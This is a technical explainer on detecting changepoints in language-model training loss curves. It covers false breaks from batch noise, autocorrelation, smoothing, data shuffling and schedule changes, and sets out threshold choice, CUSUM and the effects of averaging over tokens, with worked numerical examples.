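A hidden Markov model assumes that training is always in one of a few states, each with its own distribution of readings, and that the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) describes the run-length recursion as essentially the same as the standard algorithm for these models. However, the run-length model gives every segment new parameters, while a hidden Markov model can return to an earlier state, so it can treat a spike as a short visit to another state. Several training runs can also share the same states.

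Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, fitted such models to training runs that differed only in their random seeds. They used 14 summary statistics of the weights, such as average size and variance, but not the loss. They chose the number of states with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes each extra parameter.

This approach lets us compare runs in ways that a list of changepoints doesn't. When one-layer transformers learned to add numbers modulo 113, some runs went directly from the initial state to the low-loss state, while others passed through one or two extra states and took longer. Hu and colleagues call a state a "detour" if some runs skip it and runs that spend more time in it tend to converge more slowly.

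However, the states cannot replace changepoints in the loss. In the addition task, the training loss fell almost all the way to zero while the runs were still in their initial state. With 40 image classifiers, the model divided every run into the same chain of states, although Hu and colleagues describe the classifiers' learning as smooth. The weights grew steadily, and a model with a fixed average for each state has to divide steady growth into steps, much as fitting flat segments to a falling loss does.

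Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, applied the method to language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. They presented the same text in four orders, one random and three sorted by linguistic measures such as word frequency. A single five-state model fitted to all four orders gave the same sequence of phases, and the order of the text mainly changed how long each phase lasted. The joint fit describes every run with the same five states, which makes the phases directly comparable. However, statistics that grow steadily in every run would probably pass through those states in the same order even if training had no distinct phases.

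## What besides structural change can produce a break?

The calculations so far mostly assumed that noise is independent across steps and has a constant standard deviation of 0.02 nats. In real training runs, the noise is often correlated and its size changes. Engineers also adjust the learning rate, data and hardware during the run. Any of these can lead a detector to report a changepoint when no new circuit has formed.

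### Noise from changing batches

Sampling a new batch at every step adds noise to the loss curve. The size of this noise depends more on the number of independent pieces of text in the batch than on the number of tokens, because tokens from the same document tend to be hard or easy together. If the average loss of a sequence has a standard deviation of 0.45 nats, the average over a batch of 512 independent sequences has a standard deviation of 0.45/√512, or about 0.02 nats.

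The noise therefore shrinks when the batch grows. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a 1.6-billion-parameter language model trained with batches of 768 sequences at first, 1,152 from 4 billion tokens onwards and 2,304 from 360 billion. If the sequences are independent, the noise falls by 18% at the first change and by 29% at the second. A detector that looks for any change in distribution could report both points even if nothing unusual happened to the mean loss. A detector for level shifts that uses one noise estimate for the whole run will raise too many alarms where the noise is largest. Dividing each residual by a local estimate of the noise avoids this.

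Doubling the batch size during training can also create a kink. If the loss depends mainly on the number of tokens seen, it will fall about twice as fast per step after the change, and the kink will disappear when the loss is plotted against tokens. If the loss depends mainly on the number of updates, the kink will appear in the plot against tokens instead.

The way documents fill the batches can also produce a break. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a loading method in which a document too long for one training sequence continues into the next ones, so a few long documents can dominate several batches in a row. Late in the run, the engineers switched to a buffer that picks documents at random and reads a piece of each. Step-to-step variance fell by a factor of 2.4, although the data mixture changed at the same point and may account for part of this. In a smaller experiment,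 the old method needed about twice the batch size to match the buffer's variance, and even then it produced more extreme outliers.

### Dependence between successive losses

When neighbouring batches share a long document, their losses tend to be high or low together. The simplest model of this is first-order autocorrelation:

$$\varepsilon_t = \varphi\,\varepsilon_{t-1} + \nu_t$$

Here φ is the correlation between neighbouring noise values and ν_t is new, independent noise. If ε_t has variance σ², the average of a long stretch of n readings has a variance of about

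$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\varphi}{1-\varphi}$$

With φ = 0.5 the second factor is 3, so 300 readings determine the mean only as well as 100 independent ones would. Suppose an analyst raises an alarm when an average is two standard errors above its expected value, which would happen by chance 2.3% of the time if the readings were independent. The true standard error is √3 times as large as the analyst thinks, so the threshold is only 1.15 true standard errors above the expected value, and the false-alarm rate is 12%. The false-alarm rate grows by a larger factor at stricter thresholds. At four nominal standard errors, it rises from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 95.

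The usual noise estimate makes this worse. Maidstone and colleagues' estimate of σ uses second differences, which have a variance of 6σ² if the noise is independent but only 2.5σ² if φ = 0.5. In the second case, the estimated variance is therefore 42% of σ², while the variance that matters for long averages is three times σ². A penalty based on second differences would be too small by a factor of about seven.

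Romano, Rigaill and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, estimate the dependence by comparing readings several steps apart. For independent noise, the difference between two readings has a variance of 2σ² however far apart they are. With φ = 0.5, the variance is σ² for neighbours and 1.5σ² for readings two steps apart, and it levels off at 2σ² as the distance grows. If the underlying mean drifts at random, the variance keeps growing with distance. Romano and colleagues measure the variance with a robust estimator, so a few real level shifts have little effect. A steady decline in the loss has no effect, because it shifts all the differences at a given distance by the same amount.

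The easiest correction is to multiply the penalty by (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), with σ² estimated correctly. In simulations by Romano and colleagues, inflating the penalty in this spirit did surprisingly well unless φ was above 0.5. For stronger dependence, their own method, DeCAFS, was the most accurate whenever there were changes to find. DeCAFS models the autocorrelation and also lets the mean drift slightly at every step. If σ_η is the standard deviation of the drift in one step, a movement of size m between neighbouring steps costs

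$$\min\left(\frac{m^2}{\sigma_\eta^2},\ \beta\right)$$

Small movements therefore count as drift, and only large ones count as changepoints.

Romano and colleagues tested DeCAFS on measurements from drilling a well, the same kind of data that Adams and MacKay used. A standard method that assumes independent noise found far too many changes, and it still found too many when they raised its penalty for each added change. DeCAFS divided the data into layers of rock much more reasonably.

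Allowing for drift can make DeCAFS miss gradual changes in a loss curve. Suppose the independent noise is 0.02 nats, the drift is 0.001 nats per step and the penalty for a changepoint is 22.6, which is 2 ln n for a run as long as OPEN-1B's. A sudden shift of 0.05 nats in the middle of a long stretch improves the fit by about 62, so DeCAFS should report it. But the invented run's bump spreads the same 0.05 nats over 200 steps, and the model can fit it as drift with a drift penalty of only 12.5. DeCAFS would probably miss that bump, and it would be even more likely to treat a slow induction-head bump as drift.

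Block resampling corrects the p-value without a formula for the dependence between readings. The analyst fits a smooth curve with no break, cuts the residuals into blocks of consecutive readings, and draws blocks at random until they fill a series as long as the original. Adding this series to the smooth curve gives an artificial run with realistic noise and no break. The analyst then computes the p-value from thousands of such runs, as in Hansen's simulation, but with blocks that keep the correlation lost when using his independent multipliers.

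The blocks have to be much longer than the span over which readings are correlated. With φ = 0.5, blocks of 10 readings give a variance factor of 2.6 instead of the correct 3, while blocks of 50 give 2.92. If the noise changes size during training, the analyst should draw blocks from the same part of the run. Resampling can't help with fluctuations that last a quarter of the run, because the run contains too few independent blocks of that length.

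### Smoothing creates dependence

In a 20-step moving average, neighbouring values share 19 of their 20 readings, so they have a correlation of 0.95 even if the original noise is independent. The average also turns a sudden drop into a ramp, and if it uses only current and past readings, the middle of the ramp comes about 10 steps after the drop.

Spikes are more misleading. A 20-reading moving average turns one reading that is 0.5 nats too high into a plateau of 20 readings, each 0.025 nats too high. It also cuts the visible noise from 0.02 to about 0.0045 nats, so a detector would report two clear level shifts, both caused by a single hard batch.

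Exponential smoothing, a common option in the software that displays loss curves, replaces each reading with

$$s_t = a\,s_{t-1} + (1-a)\,y_t$$

This smoothing turns independent noise into noise with exactly the first-order autocorrelation described above, with φ = a. At a = 0.99, the variance factor is 199, and the smoothed curve takes about 300 steps to show 95% of a sudden change.

If the full log is too long for a detector, averages over separate blocks are much safer than a moving average. When the raw noise has φ = 0.5, the averages of neighbouring 20-step blocks have a correlation of about 0.04, and at most one block mixes values from before and after a sudden change.

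### Loss spikes and capped costs

Fearnhead and Rigaill prove that one sufficiently extreme reading will get a segment of its own under any cost that keeps growing as the reading moves further from the segment's mean. The Huber cost, a standard robust choice that grows in a straight line for large deviations, therefore only postpones the problem. They recommend the biweight cost, which stops growing at a cap:

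$$\min\{(y-\theta)^2,\ K^2\}$$

Here θ is the segment's fitted level, and a reading counts as an outlier if it differs from θ by more than K. Capping the cost of each reading means that every segment must be longer than the penalty divided by the cap. With K at three standard deviations, the cap is 9 in units of the noise variance, so the penalty of 22.6 requires at least three readings per segment.

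The capped cost protects against isolated bad batches but not against longer spikes. Fitting a 30-step spike as a run of outliers could add up to 270 to the total cost, while fitting it with two changepoints adds only 45. A penalty of about 135 per changepoint would keep such a spike from being marked, but a real level shift of one standard deviation would then need about 270 readings on each side to be detected, compared with 45 before. A model that allows a temporary departure, like the epidemic changepoints in the first section, is better for long spikes. For monitoring during a run, *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) builds the capped cost into an online detector.

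Analysts often delete outliers by hand before looking for changes. Fearnhead and Rigaill note that most published analyses of the drilling data, including Adams and MacKay's, used a version with the probe's malfunctions removed. On the original data, a squared-error search can't distinguish those malfunctions from changes in the rock. Results on a cleaned series can therefore make a detector look more reliable than it would be on a live loss curve.

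### OPEN-1B: the training loss rises while the model improves

OPEN-1B is unusually well suited to studying false breaks. Gensyn, which trained it, released all the training data, the code and a checkpoint every 100 steps, and made every step exactly reproducible. The run lasted 80,957 steps and 400 billion tokens. Engineering problems split it into seven segments, but each one restarted from a saved checkpoint, and Donaghy and colleagues checked that the repeated steps matched the originals, so the interruptions can't explain a break in this run.

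The loss on the training batches and the loss on a fixed held-out set nevertheless tell different stories:

| Tokens (billions) | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 350 | 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training loss, 2,000-step mean (nats) | 2.64 | 2.56 | 2.61 | 2.66 | 2.56 | 2.59 | 2.60 |
| Held-out loss (nats) | 2.70 | 2.65 | 2.63 | 2.61 | 2.60 | 2.59 | 2.58 |

The smoothed training loss rises by 0.10 nats between 150 and 250 billion tokens, then falls back by 300 billion. The held-out loss falls throughout. Donaghy and colleagues plot the step-to-step noise but don't give a figure for it. If it were 0.02 nats with an autocorrelation of 0.5, the rise would be about 90 standard errors, so ordinary batch noise can't be the cause.

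They attribute the swings to differences in the mix of data between batches. The shuffling method may explain how these differences could last so long. For each source, such as web pages or code, the data loader puts the files in random order and then shuffles documents only within each file. If files differ in difficulty, the training text can become harder or easier for a long stretch. Since the data and checkpoints are public, anyone could test this by scoring the batches from both periods with a single frozen checkpoint.

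In this run, the weights that produce the attention heads' queries and keys stop growing somewhere between 120 and 180 billion tokens, around the time the smoothed training loss turns upwards. Without the held-out loss, someone could easily mistake this coincidence for a connection.

A power law without a floor explains 71% of the variance in the smoothed training loss and 93% in the held-out loss. Donaghy and colleagues therefore use the training curve "as a stability diagnostic only" and base their conclusions about convergence on the held-out set. Besides the mix of data, smoothing may also worsen the fit to the training loss. At 10 billion tokens, or step 2,544, the smoothed training loss is 3.46 nats, while the fitted curve gives 3.10 and the held-out loss is 3.09. If the smoothed value is the mean of the latest 2,000 steps, it includes losses from as far back as step 545, when the model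 was much worse.

Even the held-out curve departs from its fitted power law, lying above it at 10 billion tokens, below it from 50 to 200 billion, and above it again from 300 billion. Omitting a loss floor from the fit would produce this pattern, and a segmented regression on log-log axes could fit a spurious kink to it. Donaghy and colleagues report that the data don't determine a floor over this range.

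### Events outside the model

In *Marin 32B Retrospective*, the open-source project Marin describes a false break that looked like a lasting change. Near step 190,000, its 32-billion-parameter model's training loss shifted to a new level and never returned, while the validation loss stayed stable. The planned data mixture hadn't changed. The team traced the shift to its shuffling formula, which took the document at position

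$$p(x) = (a\,x + b) \bmod N$$

for the x-th draw from a dataset of N documents. If a is very small or very large compared with N, successive draws come from neighbouring parts of the dataset, and the training text passes through distinct phases. The team went back to step 160,000 and repeated this part of the run with a better shuffle, and the shift disappeared. It also replaced some of the mathematical data, so the repeat didn't isolate the shuffle completely.

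The same run contains several other possible breaks. At step 18,500, the team went from four groups of processors to three, which shrank the batch from 8,192 to 7,680 sequences. The batch grew back at step 21,010. At step 80,000, after frequent loss spikes, the team added a normalisation step to the attention layers and warmed the learning rate up again. The spikes stopped, but the loss jumped and took about 300 steps, or 10 billion tokens, to recover. At step 160,000, both the learning-rate schedule and the data mixture changed, so a break there could come from either.

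Learning-rate schedules can produce gradual bends as well as sudden ones, and the long warm-up may have delayed the break that Mircea and colleagues found in OLMo-7B. Hardware can also bend the curve when the training method lets it affect the updates. In *Agora* (2026), a system for training a model on computers spread across the internet, researchers deliberately replaced some of the machines at step 6,500. The loss kept falling, but more slowly for a while. This would appear as two kinks in the curve, one where the decline slows and one where it speeds up again.

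### Checking a detected break

The easiest check is to compare the break with the run's log, which should include unplanned changes as well as the schedule. Marin's team, for instance, accidentally switched off a limit on the size of updates for a few thousand steps. But a match in time can be a coincidence. If a 100,000-step run has 20 logged events at random times, and the break could be up to 250 steps earlier or later than estimated, the chance that at least one event falls in that window is about 10%.

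Next, the analyst should evaluate the checkpoints around the break on a fixed set of text. If the break does not appear there, as it did not for OPEN-1B and Marin, the training data are the likely cause. The frozen-copy control from the previous section tests the same explanation by holding the model fixed while the data vary. A break that does appear on the fixed set could still result from a learning-rate change.

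Repeating the run with new random seeds separates causes that depend on chance from those that don't. Changing one seed at a time helps, because a break caused by an unusual stretch of text should move or disappear with a new data order but stay in place with new initial weights. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the smoothed losses of repeated runs differed by 0.011 nats on average when only the initial weights changed, and by 0.016 when only the data order changed. Because these differences are as large as a break of 0.01 nats, it is better to compare the timing and shape of such a break across runs than the level of the loss.

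Two runs may not be enough. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) shows four runs that differed only in their seeds. Two diverged, one spiked and quickly recovered, and one stayed stable. The study therefore repeated each setting with 20 seeds.

Few people can afford to train a large model several times to see whether a break recurs. *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests a rough substitute, which is to measure the variation between a single run's final checkpoints. Across a set of benchmarks, this correlated strongly with the variation between runs that differed in initial weights (R² of 0.82) or data order (0.86). Those figures are for benchmark results, though, and the variation between checkpoints can't show whether a particular break would recur.

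A model that can't form the suspected structure is a stronger control, like the one-layer models in the induction-head study. It should see the same data in the same order, with the same schedule. The table gives the pattern to expect from each kind of cause:

| Cause | On a fixed evaluation set | With a new data order | In a model that can't form the structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unusual stretch of training text | Usually absent | Moves or disappears | Present |
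| Scheduled learning-rate change | Present | Same step | Present |
| Chance instability | Present if a checkpoint catches it | Usually moves or disappears | Unpredictable |
| Structural change | Present if the text uses the new ability | Similar step, if its timing is stable | Absent |

The last check is to see which tokens account for the break. The analyst should look for more sharp drops in token loss than in neighbouring windows, because such drops occur throughout training. Wang and colleagues show examples from all parts of training, and they have released the loss trajectories of a million tokens. If the learning times of a million tokens were spread evenly over 100,000 steps, about 5,000 would fall in any 500-step window. The analyst should also look for something that the affected tokens have in common, such as completing a repeated phrase, and check that the pattern holds in a second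 set of tokens that wasn't used to find it.

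## How does the threshold trade false alarms against misses?

Every detector turns the data into a score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The score is usually the estimated size of a change divided by its standard error. Lowering the threshold detects more of the real changes but also raises more false alarms.

For a test on one finished stretch of a loss curve, the false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when nothing has changed. Power is the probability of an alarm when a change of a given size has occurred, so the probability of a miss is one minus the power.

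A detector that runs throughout training needs different measures, because noise alone will eventually push its score past any threshold. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) adds that the probability of a false alarm isn't well defined when the changepoint is fixed but unknown. The usual measure is therefore the average run length to false alarm, the mean number of steps before the first alarm in a run where nothing changes. Its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate per step. The other measure is the detection delay, the number of steps between a change and the alarm.

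### The smallest change a window can show

Suppose an analyst suspects a change at the middle of a window of n steps. The noise is independent with standard deviation s, and the baseline is a straight line whose level and slope the analyst has to estimate from the same window. Least squares then estimates the size of the change with a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{R}}$$

R measures how much of the change's shape a straight line can't fit. If the shape is a series of n numbers, R is the sum of their squares after subtracting the best-fitting line.

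A level shift of size 1 has the shape −½ before the middle and +½ after it, and its squares add up to n/4. But a sloping line also starts low and ends high. The best one accounts for three quarters of that sum, which leaves R = n/16. A kink has the shape zero up to the middle and then rises by 1 per step. Its squares add up to about n³/24, and the best line accounts for seven eighths of that, which leaves R = n³/192. The standard errors are therefore

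$$\text{SE(level shift)} = \frac{4s}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{SE(kink)} = s\sqrt{\frac{192}{n^3}}$$

If the analyst knew the baseline was flat, the standard error of a level shift would be 2s/√n. Allowing for a slope doubles the standard error, so the analyst needs four times as many steps to get the same precision.

### An illustrative example

In an invented example, the noise is s = 0.03 nats and the window is n = 1,000 steps. Midway through the window, the model suddenly acquires a skill that lowers the loss by 1 nat on 1% of tokens. The typical probability of the correct answer on those tokens rises by a factor of 2.7, but the aggregate loss falls by only 0.01 nats.

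The standard error is 4 × 0.03/√1,000 = 0.0038 nats, so the expected score is 0.01/0.0038, or about 2.6. The actual score varies around this value with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what happens if the analyst looks only for drops:

| Threshold (standard errors) | False alarms per 100 unchanged windows | Chance of detecting the drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.3 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 36% |
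| 4 | 0.003 | 9% |

No threshold in the table keeps both false alarms and misses low. Reducing both at once requires a higher expected score, from either less noise or a longer window.

The assumed noise of 0.03 nats is realistic for small batches. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard error of 0.00063 nats for the loss of a 50-million-parameter model on 204,800 held-out sequences, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.285 nats across individual sequences. A batch of 64 sequences, the best size for that model, would then have noise of 0.036 nats. At that noise level, the expected score falls to 2.2, and a threshold of 2 detects the drop 59% of the time. With 512 sequences, the noise is only 0.013 nats, the expected score is 6.3, and even a threshold of 4 detects the drop 99% of the time.

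These figures are probably optimistic for a training log, because they come from held-out text and leave out the effects of shared documents and correlation between steps. Estimating s from the log itself is better. In the same work, the sampling error shrinks as models get larger and are trained for longer, so a drop of 0.01 nats should be easier to see in a large model than in a small one, other things being equal.

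The example also assumes that the skill appears in a single step. If the same drop happens at a steady rate over W steps in the middle of the window, the level-shift estimate shrinks on average by a factor of

$$\left(1-\frac{W}{n}\right)^2$$

because the straight baseline absorbs part of a gradual fall. Spreading the drop over 200 of the 1,000 steps reduces the expected score from 2.6 to 1.7, and the chance of detecting it at a threshold of 2 from 74% to 38%.

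### Why longer windows are not free

According to the formulas, doubling the window divides the standard error of a level shift by 1.4 and that of a kink by 2.8. But the formulas rely on the loss following a straight line apart from the shift or kink, and this becomes less true as the window grows.

If the background has a constant curvature c, its slope changes by c at every step. The centres of the two halves of the window are n/2 steps apart, so the average slope changes by cn/2 from one half to the other. A straight baseline can't represent that change, and the fit reports all of it as a kink. Measured in standard errors, the false kink is

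$$\frac{cn/2}{s\sqrt{192/n^3}} = \frac{c\,n^{5/2}}{2s\sqrt{192}}$$

Near step 2,800, the invented run from the first section has a curvature of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ nats per step squared. With noise of 0.03 nats, the false kink is about 1.4 standard errors in a window of n = 1,000 and 7.7 in a window of n = 2,000. A slowdown test with a threshold of 2 standard errors would raise a false alarm about 26% of the time in the shorter window and practically always in the longer one.

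Adding a quadratic term to the baseline removes this bias but quadruples the standard error of the kink, because a parabola looks a lot like a kink. The invented run's kink is a slope change of 0.00004 nats per step. With n = 1,000, its expected score is 3.0 with a straight baseline, ignoring the bias, but only 0.8 with a curved one. So early in training, much of the apparent evidence for a kink may depend on assuming that the baseline is straight.

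Curvature biases estimates of level shifts less. If the shift is at the middle of the window, constant curvature causes no bias, because a parabola is symmetrical about that point and a level shift is not. A change in the curvature still causes bias. In the invented run, it adds a false upward shift of 0.07 standard errors at n = 1,000 and about 0.9 at n = 2,000, which would hide part of a real drop. Constant curvature can also bias the estimate when the shift is off-centre, so an analyst searching for the date of a shift should centre the window on each candidate date. Late in training, the curve is so close to straight that windows of several thousand steps cause little bias.

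A long window may also contain more than one change. *Neural Network-Based Change Point Detection for Large-Scale Time-Evolving Data* (Geng and Michailidis, 2025) recommends a window equal to the square root of the series length for independent data, or 316 steps for a series of 100,000, and longer windows for dependent data. But its theory covers only large changes, which for a level shift means more than twice the standard deviation of the noise. The illustrative drop is a third of that standard deviation, and with 316 steps on each side it has an expected score of only 2.1.

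### Testing at many dates

The false-alarm rates in the table are for one window with a date chosen in advance. A run of 100,000 steps contains 100 such windows, and a threshold of 2 would give at least one false alarm in 90% of unchanged runs. Lowering that share to 5% requires a threshold of 3.3, at which the illustrative drop is detected 26% of the time.

Even this assumes that the drop falls in the middle of a window. Otherwise, the analyst has to slide the window along the curve and test about 99,000 dates, which raises the threshold to about 4.5. It would be 4.9 if the tests were independent, but neighbouring windows share almost all their readings. The score at the true date passes 4.5 only about 3% of the time. Raising that rate to 90% would take a window of about 4,800 steps.

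Evidence from outside the loss curve can justify a lower threshold. Someone who knows from attention scores that induction heads formed at a certain step can test that one date with a threshold of 2. This analyst may detect a drop that someone with only the curve would almost certainly miss. The lower threshold is valid only if the analyst fixes the date before looking at the loss.

### CUSUM and the detection delay

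The window test can't be computed until 500 steps after the change, but an online detector can raise an alarm sooner. The simplest online detector, the Shewhart chart, compares each new reading with a fixed limit. To keep false alarms to about one in 100,000 steps, the limit has to be 4.3 standard deviations from the expected value, but the chart then takes about 24,000 steps on average to detect a shift of a third of a standard deviation. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) attributes this weakness to the chart ignoring past readings.

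The statistician E. S. Page introduced an alternative in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM procedure, which adds up evidence from successive readings. Let x_t be the amount by which the loss at step t lies below its expected curve, and d the size of the drop to detect. The statistic starts at zero, and each reading updates it to

$$W_t = \max\left\{0,\ W_{t-1} + \frac{d}{s^2}\left(x_t - \frac{d}{2}\right)\right\}$$

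The added term is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the reading is after the drop than before it. CUSUM raises an alarm when W_t reaches a threshold b.

For example, let d equal s, and suppose the readings are 0.2, −0.5, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.7 in units of s. The added terms are −0.3, −1.0, 0.9, 0.4 and 1.2, so W is 0, 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.5. A threshold of 2 gives an alarm at the fifth reading. W was last zero at the second reading, so the best estimate is that the change occurred between the second and third readings. Resetting W to zero is equivalent to considering every possible starting point for the change and keeping the one with the most evidence.

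Before a drop, the added term averages −d²/2s², which keeps W near zero. Afterwards it averages +d²/2s². This average gain is the information per observation, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it gives a simple approximation for the delay:

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{b}{d^2/2s^2}$$

*Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) traces the argument for choosing the threshold to the statistician Gary Lorden. In this argument, a new test starts at every step and adds up log-likelihood ratios from that step onward. If nothing ever changes, the probability that a given test ever reaches b is at most e^(−b). Lorden proved that the mean time until the first false alarm from any of these tests is then at least e^b steps. CUSUM raises its alarm at the same step as the first of these tests to do so, so a threshold of b = ln γ guarantees an average run length of at least γ.

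A threshold of b = ln 100,000 ≈ 11.5 gives one false alarm in about 100,000 steps. The detection delay is then about 23 steps for a shift of one s and 207 steps for a shift of a third of s. These delays are close to those of Bayesian detection, where the logarithm of one over the hazard replaces b.

Lorden's criterion, published in 1971, ranks procedures by their worst-case delay, given a minimum average run length. The worst case covers every date at which the change could occur and every series of readings that could precede it. For CUSUM, the worst history leaves W at zero when the change arrives, since any higher value would be closer to the threshold. Lorden proved that no procedure can do substantially better than CUSUM as the required run length grows, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal for any run length. Moshe Pollak's less pessimistic criterion averages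 over the earlier readings, and CUSUM is also close to optimal under it when false alarms are rare.

These results assume that the analyst knows the distributions before and after the change, which is why CUSUM seems so much more powerful than the window test. The illustrative drop is a third of s, so CUSUM should detect it after about 207 steps with very few false alarms, while the window test has trouble detecting it even with 500 steps on each side. If the baseline is known exactly, the average of 207 readings has a standard error of 0.0021 nats, and the drop is 4.8 standard errors. If the analyst has to estimate the level and slope from 207 steps on each side, the same drop is only 1.7 standard errors.

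An online analyst has to extrapolate the baseline, and in the invented run the extrapolated line was 0.005 nats too low after 500 steps. With that error, a CUSUM tuned to a drop of 0.01 nats would gain no evidence on average after a real drop of that size, because the loss would lie only 0.005 nats below the line. A CUSUM tuned to a rise of 0.01 nats would lose the downward drift that protects it from false alarms.

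Choosing d is easier, because setting it too high does more harm than setting it too low. If CUSUM is tuned to a shift of one s but the real shift is a third of s, the added terms average less than zero even after the change, and the detector will usually miss it. Tuning to a third of s when the real shift is one s only lengthens the delay from 23 to about 41 steps. It therefore makes sense to tune CUSUM to the smallest change worth finding. Xie and colleagues also describe a version that tries every possible shift size at each step, but it generally has no simple update rule, so practical versions search only a recent window of readings.

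### Setting the threshold by simulation

The rule b = ln γ is safe but wasteful. A more accurate approximation by the statistician David Siegmund allows for the fact that W usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. With δ = d/s and b′ = b + 1.17δ, it gives

$$\text{average run length} \approx \frac{2\,(e^{b'}-b'-1)}{\delta^2} \qquad \text{delay} \approx \frac{2\,(b'-1+e^{-b'})}{\delta^2}$$

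For a shift of a third of s, a threshold of 11.5 gives an average run length of about 2.7 million steps, far more than the intended 100,000. Lowering the threshold to 8.2 gives the intended run length and cuts the detection delay to about 137 steps.

Xie and colleagues simulate readings whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at reading 500. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the change after 60 readings, while a threshold of 1 gives a false alarm at reading 112. For the threshold of 2, the simple formula predicts a delay of 400 readings and Siegmund's more accurate formula predicts about 250, so the short delay in this simulation was lucky. The average run length at a threshold of 2 is about 1,000 readings, so the probability of a false alarm before reading 500 was nearly 40%.

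Analysing a real log involves correlated noise, a fitted baseline and perhaps a search over dates, and no formula covers all of these together. A correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring readings triples the detection delays of a CUSUM, even one that models the correlation correctly. The threshold can be set by simulation, using block resampling to generate many runs with no changepoint and putting each one through the whole procedure, including the baseline fit and the search. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the score that 5% of the runs exceed at any point. With 1,000 runs, that rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

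For an online detector with a long average run length, simulating until every run gives a false alarm is slow. Xie and colleagues note that the time to a false alarm approximately follows an exponential distribution when the threshold is high. An analyst can therefore simulate shorter runs of m steps, record the fraction p that raise an alarm, and estimate the average run length as

$$-\frac{m}{\ln(1-p)}$$

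If 9.5% of 10,000-step runs raise a false alarm, the average run length is about 100,000 steps. This may not be strict enough, because under the same distribution a 100,000-step run would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Reducing that chance to 5% requires an average run length of about 2 million steps, but by the simple formula this lengthens detection delays by only about a quarter.

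Next, the analyst should add drops of known size to the simulated runs and count the misses. *Pi-Change* (Jacobs and Chen, 2026) uses this kind of test on simulated wearable activity-tracker data. Each series contains 13 changes between sleep and waking that the detector should find, and seven smaller changes within the day that it should ignore. A detection counts as correct if it falls within 90 minutes of a target, while detections near the seven smaller changes count as a separate type of error. A test on loss curves could count detections near learning-rate cuts the same way.

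When day and night differed only slightly, PELT missed an average of 1.7 of the 13 targets per series and reported 3.4 changepoints far from any real change. Jacobs and Chen's method raises the penalty for changepoints far from the expected times. With accurate expectations, it missed 0.5 targets and reported almost no stray changepoints. With expectations that were wrong by one to two hours, it missed 1.2 and reported 0.15 stray ones. But it reported about twice as many of the unwanted changes as PELT. Good prior information can therefore reduce both misses and stray alarms, which moving a threshold can't do. The formula of Aoyama and colleagues could supply an expected time for induction heads, but no such prediction exists for most structural changes.

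Real control runs can also test an alarm rule. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* counts a run as diverged if its loss stays more than 0.5 nats above its previous minimum for at least 600 consecutive steps. For every model size, none of the 20 runs on clean data met this condition, but zero alarms in 20 runs is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-alarm rate of up to 14% per run.

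### What each mistake costs

The usual thresholds of 2 or 3 standard errors are conventions. A better choice depends on how common real changes are and how much each kind of mistake costs. Let π be the fraction of windows that contain a real change, C_F the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. If a real change has an expected score of μ, the threshold with the lowest average cost is

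$$z = \frac{\mu}{2} + \frac{1}{\mu}\,\ln\frac{(1-\pi)\,C_F}{\pi\,C_M}$$

Suppose that one window in 100 contains the illustrative drop, for which μ = 2.6. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best threshold is about 3.1. It falls to 2 if a miss is about 16 times as bad as a false alarm, and rises to 4 if a false alarm is about 12 times as bad as a miss.

Under the same assumptions, only about a quarter of the alarms at a threshold of 2 would come from real drops, because unchanged windows are much more common than windows with a drop. At a threshold of 4, about 96% of the alarms would be real, but the detector would miss 91% of the drops.

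An engineer who uses alarms to decide when to save an extra checkpoint can use the lower threshold, because a false alarm only takes up some disk space, while a miss may lose the only record of the network during the transition. A researcher who wants to publish a list of stages in training needs a much higher threshold, since every false alarm would add a stage that never happened. The divergence rule suits labelling finished runs. Its 600-step requirement is meant to exclude spikes that recover, and the delay doesn't matter once the run is over. An engineer hoping to rescue a live run would want a faster alarm and would have to accept some false ones.

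## Why can averaging hide an abrupt change?

An abrupt change can disappear from the aggregate loss curve even without noise, because the curve averages over all tokens, and the loss on different tokens falls most at different times.

### One token's drop

Wang and colleagues describe the loss on a single token with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that moves from one level to another:

$$\ell(t) = \ell_{\text{after}} + D\,[1-\sigma(r(t-\tau))], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

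Here D is the size of the drop in nats, r is its sharpness, and τ is the learning time, when the drop is half complete. The middle 80% of the drop takes about 4.4/r steps, or 440 steps if 1/r = 100.

The rate at which this token improves is

$$-\frac{d\ell}{dt} = D\,r\,\sigma(1-\sigma)$$

where σ is evaluated at r(t − τ). This rate is a pulse, close to zero well before and well after the learning time. It peaks at τ, where σ = ½, with a height of Dr/4. For a drop of 1 nat with 1/r = 100, the peak is 0.0025 nats per step. The area under the pulse is always D, so a sharper drop has a taller and narrower pulse.

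### Adding up the pulses

The aggregate loss improves at the average of all the tokens' rates. If the pulses have roughly the same shape g, and p(τ) is the distribution of learning times, then

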